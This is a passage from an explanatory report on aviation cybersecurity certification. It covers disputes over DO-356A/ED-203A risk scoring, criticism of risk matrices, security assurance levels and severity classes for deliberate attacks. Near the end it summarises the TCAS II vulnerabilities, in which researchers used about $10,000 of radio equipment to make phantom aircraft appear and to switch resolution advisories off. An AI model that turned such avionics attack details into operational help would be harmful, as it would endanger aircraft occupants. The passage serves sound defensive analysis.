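Engineers on the joint committee argued over this kind of judgement while merging the European and American methods into one standard. According to the September 2017 minutes (RTCA, 2017), Siobvan Nyikos of Boeing said that people openly called the ED-203 method the Airbus method and the DO-356 method the Honeywell method, and that Boeing therefore needed its own.

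The Airbus method scored the effectiveness of the protection. The Honeywell method, which Johnson presented, estimated the likelihood of each threat scenario from quantitative and qualitative factors. Trust in a protective feature depended on the development assurance level of the system containing it. Boeing assessed how easy the attack would be to carry out. Chuck Royalty, a security consultant, worried that this could understate a risk, and Boeing replied that it usually made the estimate more cautious. When Nyikos asked whether the methods differed mainly in how they determined likelihood, Johnson said he had thought so until he saw the examples.

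The sharpest complaint came from Varun Khanna of the FAA. He said that at a meeting in Hamburg that summer, the group had spent eight hours on an example that took the equipment maker Teledyne ten minutes, and still could not resolve it with the European method. He said he would formally object if anyone forced him to use that method. Ravi Nori of Teledyne added that only one person at the meeting, a security architect from Airbus, knew the method well, and he could not explain how he had assigned the points.

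This is a serious criticism of a method meant to produce evidence for regulators, but it comes from one side, since Khanna and Nori were speaking in a session of the American committee without their European colleagues. Nori also said that the group could not agree on what problem it was trying to solve, and no scoring method could have fixed that. The episode shows that newcomers could not apply the method from the draft text, but it is weaker evidence about whether trained analysts would apply it consistently.

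The next day, the two committees discussed a new Airbus example together. Martin Call of Boeing asked what would happen if a design had "enough points but there are still holes". Michel Messerschmidt of Airbus answered that every method can overlook something. Call agreed but wanted the scores tied to tests in which someone other than the analyst looks for holes before the aircraft enters service. Royalty thought such testing belonged to development, while the scores were meant to provide evidence for certification. Schwindt said the committee had no guidance for such tests and was looking for a volunteer to write an example.

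Call's worry is justified, and Messerschmidt's answer doesn't remove it. A total score can't account for an attack route nobody has thought of, and points for one obstacle can hide the fact that another is missing. Airbus's example included a partial remedy. Its engineers used scores to compare options early in a design, and later had to verify that each measure had the effect they had claimed. EASA's final text also calls for testing from an attacker's point of view "when necessary", but doesn't say when that is.

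Khanna raised a more basic objection in the American session, saying that protective controls either work or they don't. A signature check with a fatal error won't stop anyone who knows about the error, however many points the check has. But an analyst doesn't know in advance which controls contain such errors, so the points are better understood as an estimate of how much work it would take an attacker to find and use one.

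The committee never settled on a single method. Everyone at the American meeting agreed that the draft was too complex, and the two groups put off deciding whether to release it for public comment until December. Nyikos had argued that the appendices should contain either no methods or Boeing's as well. When the committee met in March 2025, she referred to four "example methods" in the published ED-203A. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the same standard and score the same weakness differently, each with a respectable basis for its score.

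### An alternative from Toulouse

LAAS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, developed a method in which the analyst rates the attacker's capability and the system's exposure separately, instead of giving one protection score. The two ratings are then combined into a likelihood. Italy's defence ministry uses a method of this type as an example in its guidelines for military aircraft, *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), and notes that no shared method exists for estimating the probability of a threat.

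The analyst gives the attacker a number for each of several attributes, such as experience, knowledge of the system and available means. Dividing each number by the highest possible value for that attribute and adding the results gives the attacker's capability:

A = a₁/max₁ + a₂/max₂ + … + aₙ/maxₙ

An attacker with 2 out of 4 for experience, 3 out of 4 for knowledge and 1 out of 2 for means would score 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75 out of a possible 3. The analyst calculates exposure in the same way from attributes such as the type of architecture and the presence of weaknesses. The ministry then combines the two:

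| Exposure of the system | Very low attacker capability | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low or low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Remote | Occasional | Likely |
| Medium | Remote | Remote | Occasional | Likely | Frequent |
| High | Occasional | Occasional | Likely | Frequent | Frequent |
| Very high | Likely | Likely | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |

Designers can reduce exposure but can't make attackers less capable. Under this table, even a system with very low exposure is "likely" to suffer a successful attack from the most capable attackers. A single protection score can hide this, because it gives points for requiring an expert even if the likely attacker employs many experts. But to use the table, the analyst has to decide who will attack, and a new group or a leaked tool could suddenly change the answer. The ministry also gives no cut-offs for turning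 a total such as 1.75 into "low" or "medium", so analysts would have to agree on them first.

Because total scores can be misleading, the ministry has a separate rule that no single weakness may defeat all the protection and cause a significant safety event. A design that breaks this rule fails, however well it scores.

The ministry also suggests counting attacks in the numerical safety budget, which EASA avoids doing. For large aeroplanes, it would raise the assumed number of catastrophic conditions from 100 to 110. Under the arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion target, each condition's share of the budget would fall by about 9%. The ministry admits that it has no technical basis for the increase beyond engineering judgement. The extra 10% leaves a little more room for attacks but does not measure how likely they are.

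### The mathematical case against risk matrices

Many industries use risk matrices like the one in aviation, and the best-known criticism applies to all of them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. He then defined the true size of a risk as its frequency multiplied by its severity, and examined mathematically how well a matrix ranks risks by size.

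A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company's matrix separates low from high at a likelihood of 10% a year and a loss of $100,000. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 has an expected loss of $81,000 a year, and the matrix rates it low for likelihood and high for loss. An 11% chance of losing $110,000 has an expected loss of $12,100 a year, but the matrix rates it high for both, so the smaller risk gets the worse rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard ranks two fuel and oil hazards in the wrong order, and proposes attack trees with real quantities instead.

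Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, and that they can then be less reliable than random choice. Aircraft certification deliberately creates this pattern by requiring designers to make the worst effects the hardest to cause.

Cox also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for every risk in its top category to be larger than every risk in its bottom category. One is that no cell in the top category may share an edge with a cell in the bottom one, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-mathematicians. Risks just on either side of a shared edge are almost the same size, and the size changes along the edge, so some risks on the "worse" side are smaller than some on the "better" side. The invented airliner's scheme breaks this condition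 because it has only two verdicts. No Magic's middle verdict, negotiable, could separate the other two if its cells are in the right places.

Some of this criticism matters less for aircraft. Cox was mainly concerned with ranking risks so that an organisation can spend its money on the largest. An aircraft manufacturer must address every unacceptable risk, even when another is worse, so the ranking matters less than where the limit of acceptability lies. His comparison also needs a true frequency, and nobody has one for attacks. This makes it harder to prove the aviation matrix wrong, but also harder to show that its limits are in the right places.

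The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices for more practical reasons. He accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds that they give some consistency and encourage discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that many readers wrongly take Cox to be condemning all matrices, and that the results depend on how carefully users define the inputs. The group at the Hamburg meeting could not agree on the problem or find out where the points came from, which supports his point about inputs but hardly supports his claim about consistency.

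The publisher Wolters Kluwer recommends spending less time on whether to rate a probability 3 or 4, and more on mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls are adequate. AIA similarly told EASA that the aviation standards were meant to provide a process that would still work when the probability of attack was uncertain. Manufacturers would implement security measures suited to the consequences of each threat, monitor them in service, and update them when someone found a way around them.

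## How does severity set the security assurance level?

An analyst who assigns points to a signature check assumes that the check works. If a programmer made a mistake in the check, an attacker who finds it may need far less skill than the score suggests. DO-356A therefore also assigns each security measure a security assurance level (SAL) from 0 to 3, which determines how much the developer must do to show that the measure withstands attack. Worse effects generally require higher SALs, but the exact allocation is among the least public and most disputed parts of the standard.

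### Severity, strength and assurance

Severity is how bad the effect of an attack would be. A false attitude reading on both pilots' displays is catastrophic, however well the manufacturer protects them. Strength is how hard a security measure makes the attack if the measure works as designed. A digital signature is strong because forging one without the supplier's key would take an impractical amount of computing. Assurance is how good the evidence is that the measure, as built, matches its design.

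A measure can be strong but lack assurance. For example, a display might use an excellent signature algorithm in a badly written program that skips the check when a file is unusually long. A measure can also have assurance but little strength. A four-digit code on a maintenance port could pass every test and still be easy to guess.

Italy's defence ministry uses one assurance level for both the robustness of security measures and confidence in how engineers developed them, whereas DO-356A's levels concern only the confidence. Wind River (2022), which sells operating systems for avionics, reproduced the definitions of these DO-356A levels for its customers in *The Wind River Approach to DO-356A Certification for Avionics Systems*.

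| SAL | Degree of assurance | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Strongest | All the assurance objectives in the standard |
| 2 | Advanced | Much the same security-specific work as SAL 3, with far lighter demands on development |
| 1 | Minimum | Enough for additional protection or hardening |
| 0 | None, because the item has no protective effect | Only the initial assessment of what needs protection |

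### Which severity class needs which level

Severity first determines whether a risk is acceptable. Wind River printed the standard's whole matrix, including the limits for hazardous and catastrophic effects that EASA's text and Lomas's account leave out. A major effect is acceptable if the level of threat is moderate or lower, a hazardous effect if it is low or lower, and a catastrophic effect only if it is extremely low. Designers add security measures until the risk falls within these limits, and each measure then needs a SAL.

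The standard allocates SALs in its table 4.4, which Wind River did not reproduce. The best public clue is in the March 2025 minutes of the joint standards committee, published by RTCA. Members discussed SAL 3 plus SAL 1 for a hazardous effect, and SAL 2 plus SAL 1 for a major one. The minutes include no combination for catastrophic effects. Each pair means two security measures, which provide defence in depth because losing one does not expose the aircraft.

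The pairs look more like a proposal than the published rule. They came up after EASA presented its views on assigning SALs and argued for defence in depth against any threat condition. Matthieu Willm of Dassault Aviation said the committee couldn't update table 4.4 without dealing with older systems and recognising measures outside the aircraft. He concluded that the allocation table was too controversial for a quick amendment and belonged in DO-356B, which is due in 2029. Wind River also told its customers that the 2018 standard does not specify how many measures to use, which suggests that pairs are not yet compulsory. But the minutes call the hazardous pair "requirements", so some form of it may already be in the standard.

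Italy's defence ministry has a simpler rule for military aircraft, which it credits to DO-326A. The assurance levels run from E to A and match the severity classes one for one, so protection against a catastrophic effect needs level A and against a major effect, level C. This is easy to apply, but it leaves open whether one very well-proven measure is as good as two ordinary ones.

### What the levels require in practice

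Blecken and colleagues divide the standard's assurance objectives into two groups. One group, the security development objectives, extends work that software teams already do. For the signature check, the team would write a requirement that the display reject any file without a valid signature. It would also record its assumptions, for example that the supplier keeps its key secret. It would consider how someone might bypass or tamper with the check, and identify which parts of the program perform it. The team would also run robustness tests, which give the check abnormal inputs such as a file that breaks off halfway through its signature.

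Security-specific objectives have no counterpart in ordinary software development. One task is to look for known vulnerabilities, in which Lomas includes weaknesses in common protocols, bad configuration, and published flaws in bought-in components. To find those published flaws, the team needs a complete list of what the product contains.

Another is refutation, in which testers try to prove that the protection fails. An ordinary test might confirm that the display rejects an unsigned file, while a refutation test might try to get an altered file accepted by interrupting the power during the check or loading an old signed version with a known weakness. Lomas says ED-203A mentions fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of malformed messages to see what breaks. He recommends giving testers the design documents, the source code and access to the engineers. A real attacker may have none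 of these but may have years to work, while certification testers have only weeks.

SAL 2 mainly relaxes the development objectives. When the committee discussed the draft in 2017, Philippe Robert of AKKA noted that reviewing source code was an objective at SAL 3. A SAL 2 measure might therefore skip that review but still undergo testing from an attacker's perspective. This priority seems sensible, since even a well-kept development record is little help in finding mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

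In 2017, the committee also added an objective, for SAL 3 only, that engineers be able to monitor whether a measure is still effective. Mitch Trope of Garmin said that some architectures don't need detailed logs, and that the need for them should depend on the design. Chuck Royalty, a security consultant, agreed that not every function needs logging, but argued that if nobody can detect when a measure stops working, one should assume that it eventually will. In June 2025, members agreed that logging does not prevent attacks and serves mainly to investigate them afterwards.

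The weakest point is that nobody has defined how much testing is enough. At the same June meeting, Daniel Nguyen of Boeing said that DO-356A gives too little detail on refutation and robustness testing (RTCA, 2025). Without standard definitions, metrics or methods, suppliers and aircraft makers were following inconsistent practices. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace wanted a standard for measuring how thorough, deep and broad the testing is without dictating the steps, though he warned that developing one would cost a lot. The group planned to recommend such a standard through an FAA advisory committee whose report is due in December 2026. Until one exists, two security measures with SAL 3 may have undergone very different amounts of attack testing.

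### Why a SAL is neither a DAL nor a Common Criteria level

A security assurance level (SAL) applies to a security measure and concerns deliberate attack, whereas a development assurance level (DAL) applies to a function or item and concerns accidental errors. Evidence for one can help with the other, but even the strictest DAL doesn't require refutation.

A system's SAL and DAL can differ widely. A cabin system whose breakdown would only annoy passengers gets a low DAL, yet it may contain the barrier that keeps them out of the avionics. In September 2025, according to RTCA's record, the FAA said that applicants in such cases should explain how the protection stops an attacker from bypassing it, keeps systems isolated and prevents an attack from spreading to the rest of the aircraft. The FAA might also require an issue paper that settles the method for a particular project, but the agency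 was open to alternatives. By December, the committee had used the FAA's latest guidance to add a section on SALs and DALs to its draft clarifying report.

Italy's defence ministry ties the two levels together instead. In its example, a communications computer starts with DAL C. Its security assurance level rises to B because the security analysis shows that it is more exposed than the well-separated flight control computer. The ministry doesn't allow the DAL to be lower than the security assurance level, so the DAL rises to B too. For software, DO-178C would then add seven objectives, none of them about security. Meeting them should remove some errors that attackers could use, but the FAA's approach directs the effort more precisely at the barrier.

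*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) compares Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, with IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). IEC 62443 has four levels but allows a different one for each of seven kinds of requirement, such as access control and data integrity. The paper suggests that the number four may come from safety standards, most of which also have four levels.

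During the drafting of DO-356A in 2017, Dassault formally objected that the text had no table matching SALs to EALs. Such a table would let a supplier reuse evidence from a product that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The European members tried to make one but found that the levels did not correspond. Robert pointed out that SAL 3 included source code review, which Common Criteria introduces only at EAL 4. A product with EAL 3 could therefore lack evidence that SAL 3 required.

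Shifting the numbers by one would not solve this. Common Criteria grades many things separately. For testing, *sec-certs* (2023) explains, one set of levels grades how much of the product the tests cover and another grades how deeply they examine it. EALs and SALs are different bundles of such grades. Common Criteria also applies only to individual items, whereas some SAL objectives concern a system or the whole aircraft.

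The committee instead explained in the text how applicants could reuse Common Criteria evidence, and planned to improve an appendix that traces individual objectives between the schemes. According to RTCA's 2017 minutes, EASA said an applicant could propose an equivalence and negotiate it with the authorities. Proposing an equivalence is more work than reading one from a table, but it makes the applicant find the gaps between the schemes.

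Reuse has practical limits too. Separation kernels are software that keeps programs on one computer apart. Wind River says that a US body withdrew a Common Criteria profile for them in 2011, and that existing profiles dropped to EAL 2 in the United States. Wind River concludes that makers of modern operating systems can't rely on the kind of earlier approval that DO-356A suggests. In December 2025, EASA told the joint committee that guidance on off-the-shelf parts was critical because applicants' approaches varied widely, from service history to Common Criteria. According to RTCA, the committee noted the need but formed no group to address it.

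### SALs for the invented airliner

On the invented airliner, only the gateway filter protects against the blank display, and only the signature check protects against a file altered on the maintenance laptop. Both protect against a false attitude display caused through the cabin Wi-Fi.

The assignments below use the pairs from March 2025. SAL 3 plus SAL 1 for the catastrophic effect is an assumption, made because a catastrophic effect needs at least as much assurance as a hazardous one. A real applicant might have to do more.

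| Security measure | Blank display, from the Wi-Fi | False attitude, from the Wi-Fi | False attitude, from the laptop | SAL to assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway filter | 2 | 1 | Not on this route | 2 |
| Signature check | No protection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Still missing | A SAL 1 measure | Nothing | A SAL 1 measure | |

The filter needs SAL 2 because it is the main protection against the blank display. It would need only SAL 1 as a second barrier against false attitude, but the same equipment serves both purposes.

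The pairs also show two gaps that the scores did not. The filter alone brought the blank display's score to an acceptable 15, but a pair requires a second measure, which might be programming the display to ignore data that arrives too fast. On the laptop route, a second mechanic could compare the file's digital fingerprint with one that the supplier sends separately. The committee has not settled the arguments that determine whether either addition would count as a SAL 1 measure.

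The two original measures also differ in how much evidence already exists for them. The signature check is part of display software that the manufacturer must already develop to DAL A, so the team can reuse much of that evidence. The safety engineers may have given the gateway a low DAL if they judged that a fault in it would only deprive passengers of the moving map. The filter's developers would then have little evidence to reuse, and they would have to answer the FAA's questions about bypass and isolation.

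### Is SAL 1 worth anything?

Martin Call of Boeing complained in 2017 that SAL 1 was useless because it counted for nothing in the draft. He wanted it for systems whose own failure has a minor effect or none, particularly those that give an attacker a way into a more important system. He said suppliers and Boeing's own engineers would not bother to protect these systems if the standard ignored them. Dan Johnson of Honeywell thought the risk assessment should decide whether a case needed SAL 2 or SAL 3. Another member reminded Call that the committee dealt with security only where it affects safety.

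Call's example of an entry point is less of a problem than it seems, because the scheme classes an attack by its final effect. A measure on the cabin server can earn a high SAL if it protects the flight displays, even though the aircraft can fly safely without the server's films. His point about incentives is stronger. Engineers who are told that their system needs no security evidence may leave openings that the risk assessment missed.

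Thales raised a related problem. Its engineers wanted credit for hardening existing software, which means making it more resistant to attack, for example by tightening how it handles input. Johnson replied that hardening was part of the assurance work for SAL 2 and SAL 3, and that the security measure was the operating system itself. Michel Messerschmidt of Airbus thought a security measure need not add a new function. The published definition allows SAL 1 for hardening, which seems to support Messerschmidt and Thales. The display that ignores excess data could then reasonably be assigned SAL 1.

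### Credit for people and ground equipment

At the March 2025 meeting, EASA offered more flexibility in recognising SAL 1 for measures that are not technical features of the aircraft, such as ground equipment. It argued that applicants should be able to claim credit for existing controls around the aircraft, especially where an organisation runs a formal information security management system.

Members raised several objections. One asked how ground equipment could have SAL 2 when nobody certifies it. Schwindt said it was inconsistent to apply SALs to what people do, because SALs describe technical solutions. Trope added that not every operator falls under the European rules that require such a management system. Ben Nagel of CyberBen took a middle position and would count physical and operational controls if the applicant had evidence that they worked.

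Nagel's condition is good, but later meetings suggest it would be hard to satisfy. In June, Boeing said that manufacturers had not validated many of their assumptions about operators, but that it was taking steps to correct this. In December, airlines said they struggled to secure ground equipment, which often lacked hardening and access control and had old vulnerabilities that nobody would fix. A second mechanic who compares fingerprints might deserve SAL 1 at an airline that trains and audits its staff, but the manufacturer has to certify the aircraft before it knows every airline that will fly it.

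### Older equipment and modifications

Willm warned in March that requiring SAL 3 plus SAL 1 for hazardous effects could cause problems for older systems. A display designed decades ago may not have the computing power to check a signature, and nobody has the development records for it that the standard now calls for. In June, members discussed checking the integrity of such equipment's software off the aircraft, which again raises the question of whether to give credit for ground equipment.

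Sarah Stern of Boeing suggested that an applicant whose old equipment couldn't meet a new minimum could propose an alternative means of compliance. Marshall Gladding, also of Boeing, asked whether a note could give older equipment special treatment. But Schwindt pointed out that "legacy" equipment has no legal definition, and Trope thought it would be difficult to write one. If the definition were too broad, companies could keep selling weak designs simply because they were old.

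This is more urgent when an aircraft is modified. Anup Raje of Honeywell said in June that companies often have to replace obsolete parts or add safety improvements, and that new security objectives could hinder that work. He wanted the risk assessment to focus on what the new part adds, as long as the change didn't make the aircraft less safe. Schwindt stressed that a change must not worsen existing security problems. Nicolas Durandeau of EASA advised first analyzing what the change affects, then assessing the risk and asking the authorities which measures apply.

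Raje's approach is reasonable for a like-for-like replacement. It is riskier when the new part connects old equipment to an outside network, exposing that equipment to attacks its designers never considered. At the June meeting the committee abandoned a planned interim amendment to DO-356A. In December it set up a small team to agree a position on older and modified equipment for the clarifying report, which could explain the existing rules but not change them.

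### Should the two measures have to be independent?

Two measures provide little depth if the same mistake defeats both. Suppose the gateway filter and the signature check use the same purchased software library, and an attacker finds a flaw in it. The measures would still be rated SAL 2 and SAL 3, but the attacker could get through both. EASA therefore wanted applicants to consider diversity, independence and isolation, to a degree that depends on the threat condition.

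DO-356A's chapter on architecture is only advice. Willm said its main aim should be defence in depth, meaning the aircraft can withstand the loss of one or more measures. He saw independence as one way to achieve this, not as an aim in itself. Logan Cummings of GE Aerospace feared that prescriptive rules on architecture would hinder new designs. Trope asked how anyone would define a sufficient level of defence if the standard required one. Schwindt wanted guidance on how to analyse and demonstrate independence, and opposed banning particular architectures outright.

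Schwindt's proposal seems the best of these. A ban might exclude a safe design, while a rule that only counts measures would accept the two that share a library. Requiring applicants to look for weaknesses that the measures have in common would catch the shared library and still let applicants choose their own solution. Italy's defence ministry has a similar rule that no single vulnerability may lead to a catastrophe. However, the measures may share a weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

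### Major effects on airliners and small aeroplanes

Schwindt warned in March 2025 that EASA could justify requiring SAL 2 plus SAL 1 for major effects because its definition of an unsafe condition includes "frequent" major effects. The FAA's narrower definition covers only effects that could seriously injure or kill people. A manufacturer might then need two measures against a blank display in Europe, but have grounds to argue for fewer in the United States. EASA's definition makes more sense if an attacker could blank displays on flight after flight, since each occasion gives the crew another chance to make a mistake.

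For small aeroplanes, ASTM's practice F3532-23 requires added protection only against effects more severe than major, so a blank display with only a major effect would need none. But ASTM also requires applicants to address attacks that cause a hazardous or catastrophic effect by spreading through connected systems, so they can't dismiss a minor system without checking what it connects to.

FAA official Jeff Burkey told the joint committee in December 2025 that the agency already accepts the practice as a way to comply with its equipment rules for small aeroplanes. EASA was planning to recognise it for levels 1 to 3, which would exclude level 4, aeroplanes with 10 to 19 passenger seats.

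## Does a severity scale built for failures fit a deliberate attacker?

The severity classes fit attacks well because they describe what happens to an aircraft, not why it happens. Some assumptions that safety engineers make when they use the classes fit attacks less well. For example, they assume that failures happen at random and seldom coincide, but an attacker can choose when to cause a failure and can cause several at once.

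### The case for one scale

A pilot flying in cloud whose display shows a false horizon can't tell whether a programming error or an intruder caused it, and investigators may need months to find out. If attacks had their own severity classes, engineers would have to know the cause before they could rate the effect.

A shared scale also helps safety and security engineers settle conflicts. The two groups compete for the same computing power and test time, and a measure that helps one can create work for the other. On the invented airliner, both teams can tell from the shared classes that the signature check is worth having, but also that a mistake in it needs attention because it could blank both displays. If the security team's worst class were the theft of passenger data, the teams couldn't compare their ratings.

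This argument covers effects that engineers already know about. It doesn't show that a list written for accidents includes the effects an attacker would choose, and most of the objections are based on that gap.

### Several small effects at once

At the joint standards committee's September 2017 meeting, Martin Call of Boeing asked what the overall effect is if someone can do two things at once, each with a minor effect. The only reply RTCA recorded was a brief remark from Peter Skaves of the FAA about credit for independence.

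Suppose an attacker wipes the charts from the pilots' tablets and also triggers a string of false maintenance messages. Each alone adds slightly to the crew's workload, so each is classed as minor. Together, on an approach in bad weather, they may add significantly to it, which is part of the definition of major.

Safety engineers can usually ignore pairs of independent minor failures. If each failure happens once in 1,000 flight hours, both will happen in the same hour about once in a million hours. That is ten times rarer than the limit for a major effect, so the pair matters only if the combined effect is hazardous or worse. An attacker who can reach both systems can cause both failures at will. The aviation matrix accepts minor effects at every level of threat, so both systems may be unprotected.

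An analyst can handle this within the existing scale by recording the pair as a single threat condition and classing it as major. Finding such pairs is the hard part, because an aircraft with 100 minor conditions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to assess. It is more practical to take each entry point, list everything an attacker could reach from it, and class the total effect.

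### The worst moment of flight

An attacker can wait for the worst moment to strike. This has little effect on the severity classes, because safety engineers consider each phase of flight and can base the class on the worst one. But it can make the probability estimates too low, because engineers reduce them when the dangerous moment is rare.

Collision-avoidance equipment gives a clear example. The standard system on airliners, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. This instruction is called a resolution advisory. FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017), the agency's guidance on installing the system, limits the probability of a missing advisory near airports to 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, if the crew has had no warning that the system has failed. Applicants may assume that a potentially threatening aircraft turns up there once every ten hours.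 On those figures, a system that was silently dead for one hour in every thousand would still meet the limit:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per flight hour

Multiplying by one-tenth is valid for a random fault, which is no more likely when another aircraft is near. An attacker who wanted a collision would disable the system when traffic was heavy, so the factor would no longer apply. Security analysts should therefore take the severity class from the safety assessment but leave out any factor for rare conditions, which they can do only if the safety engineers recorded it separately.

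### One flaw in many aircraft

The scale rates the effect on one aircraft and the people in it, so an attack that could bring down twenty airliners gets the same class as an attack that could bring down one. This may not matter much at the top of the scale, since a catastrophic effect already calls for the strongest protection in the scheme.

This matters more in the middle of the severity scale. Suppose 500 airliners of one type are in the air, and each has a fault with a major effect once in 100,000 flight hours on average. A crew somewhere in the fleet will meet the fault about every 200 hours, and controllers will be free to help. If an attacker used a shared flaw to cause the same effect on fifty of these aircraft within an hour, the controllers might not cope, although the effect on each aircraft would still be classed as only major.

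Regulators already use development assurance levels to deal with programming errors, which are also present in every copy of the software. But crews normally meet the conditions that trigger an error on different flights and days, whereas an attack could affect many aircraft at once. To capture this difference, analysts would need to record how many, and the five severity classes don't include that number.

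### Harmless systems as entry points

Classifying an attack by its final effect accounts for entry points that are harmless in themselves, such as the cabin server, but only if the analyst knows every connection. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) describes the usual division of an aircraft's networks into separate domains for flight control, airline information and passengers. Some components that link the control systems to the ground also serve the passengers, so the separation "is not absolute".

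Pilots' tablets, which hold charts and calculate takeoff speeds, are harder to deal with because the aircraft manufacturer may have no say in how an airline sets them up. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists malware that spreads from such tablets into the avionics as a threat to planned electric air taxis. At the 2017 meeting, Skaves said that certification offers no way to evaluate security controls placed in a tablet. Call replied that the rules for airline operations do. The aircraft manufacturer may therefore have to assign a severity class to an attack that begins in equipment it doesn't control.

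### Harm that isn't about safety

Aircraft rules don't cover stolen card numbers or most disruption. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 through simulated wireless attacks on three safety systems. The pilots flew avoidance manoeuvres, turned back or diverted to other airports. A diversion that ends in a safe landing may have a low severity class, but it is expensive, and a few dozen would be enough for an attacker who wanted to close an airport.

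The FAA's proposed rule would have applicants reduce risks as necessary for "functionality" as well as safety, but the FAA explains that this duty covers only weaknesses that may affect the safety of the airplane. The agency may also lack the power to require more, because it proposed the rule under a law that lets it set the design standards it finds necessary for safety.

The narrow scope lets engineers rank the five classes, because all of them concern danger to one aircraft and the people aboard. Adding financial losses to the same scale would force someone to decide how many cancelled flights equal an injury. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, avoids this by rating safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately. Airlines and manufacturers could do the same without changing the safety classes.

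### Threats that change after certification

At the 2017 meeting, Call raised the same worry about an aircraft's 40-year life that Lufthansa later raised with EASA. Patrick Morrissey of Rockwell Collins agreed with Call about encryption and added that, outside encryption, somebody might find a new vulnerability in a part.

Neither event is a reason to change the severity class, because only the level of threat rises. Operators keep the protection working through an aircraft network security program, which goes beyond ordinary maintenance instructions.

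A class can still become wrong if people start to use a system differently. Pilots once flew every resolution advisory by hand, but *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) points out that some modern airliners can now fly them automatically. A false advisory could then move the aircraft before the pilot had done anything. If the original class was based on the crew noticing something odd first, it would now be too low. An applicant who adds the automatic mode has to reassess the change, but could miss this problem by looking only at wiring and data flows.

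### Starting from losses: STPA-Sec

William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed starting with the outcomes an organisation most needs to prevent. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), they argued that security specialists concentrate too little on these outcomes and too much on attackers, whom they can't control. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends Leveson's safety method, which treats accidents as failures of control, not just as chains of component failures.

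The people responsible for a system first agree on the losses they will not accept, such as deaths, a failed mission or a leaked secret. Analysts then list the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands that go out and the information that comes back. For every command, they ask how it could cause harm:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
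- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analysts look for causes, including attacks, only after that. For example, TCAS II can tell pilots to climb to avoid a collision. The loss is a collision, and the dangerous state is two aircraft too close together. An instruction to climb is harmful if there is nothing below and a real aircraft above. One possible cause is a false report of an aircraft below, so the analysts would ask how the system checks such reports.

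The order of work in STPA-Sec is similar to aviation's. ASTM also has analysts start with effects and work backwards to attacks, and deaths would be near the top of the list of harms in either method. The practical differences are relevant to the objections above. Timing is a standard question in STPA-Sec, a single diagram of all the controls makes it easier to notice that one attacker could interfere with two of them, and the list of losses can include loss of privacy and disruption.

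However, STPA-Sec does not rate how easily an attack could succeed or how much protection each loss deserves. Young and Leveson would probably call that a strength, since such ratings can be guesswork, but a regulator still has to decide when an applicant has done enough. STPA-Sec is therefore more useful for finding threat conditions than for replacing the severity classes. An applicant could use it to add threat conditions to the list and then rate each new one on the existing scale.

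### The TCAS II vulnerabilities

On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a security notice, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describing two vulnerabilities in the system. An attacker with suitable radio equipment could make non-existent aircraft appear on the pilots' display, which might trigger resolution advisories. An attacker could also pose as a ground station and switch the advisories off.

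The notice followed laboratory work by Longo and colleagues. Earlier attempts to create false aircraft had failed because TCAS II calculates distance from how long a radio reply takes to arrive, and one attempt replied more than a thousand times too slowly. Alex Lomas, a security tester, had told a hacking conference that this timing made the system difficult to deceive in realistic conditions. Longo and colleagues succeeded with commercially available equipment of a kind they priced at around $10,000. Their work therefore raised the level of threat but did not change the effect of a false advisory.

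The tests used certified Garmin avionics, including the collision-avoidance processor, transponder and cockpit display. A simulator supplied altitude and speed as if the equipment were in flight. The antennas sat inside a shielded metal enclosure so that no signal could reach real aircraft. A camera recorded the display for software to read.

In the first set of trials, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles away. Over 25 runs, the displayed distance differed from the intended distance by a median of about 125 metres. Resolution advisories appeared when the false aircraft seemed to be about 800 metres away. In another 200 trials, the false aircraft stayed still at close range, and the advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. Every attempt to switch the advisories off worked as soon as the equipment received the signal.

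The tests show that certified equipment accepts the false signals, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on aircraft in flight. Nothing else was transmitting on the frequency in the tests, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals among many and track that aircraft as it moved. Longo and colleagues estimated an 80% chance of triggering an advisory while an airliner crossed the 4.2 kilometres within which their method worked. That estimate assumes cruising speed, but a cruising airliner is usually about ten kilometres up, out of reach from the ground.

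### Two ways of rating the same weakness

CISA scored both vulnerabilities under versions 3.1 and 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 for flaws in all kinds of software. OpenCVE's database entry *CVE-2024-9310* (2025) gives the version 4 score for false aircraft, and Net Services Group's repost of CISA's text (2025) gives the one for disabled advisories.

The aviation severity classes for attacks come from the FAA's rules for faults with the same effects. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, Maggard (2023) lists missing and incorrect advisories as hazardous and false ones as major.

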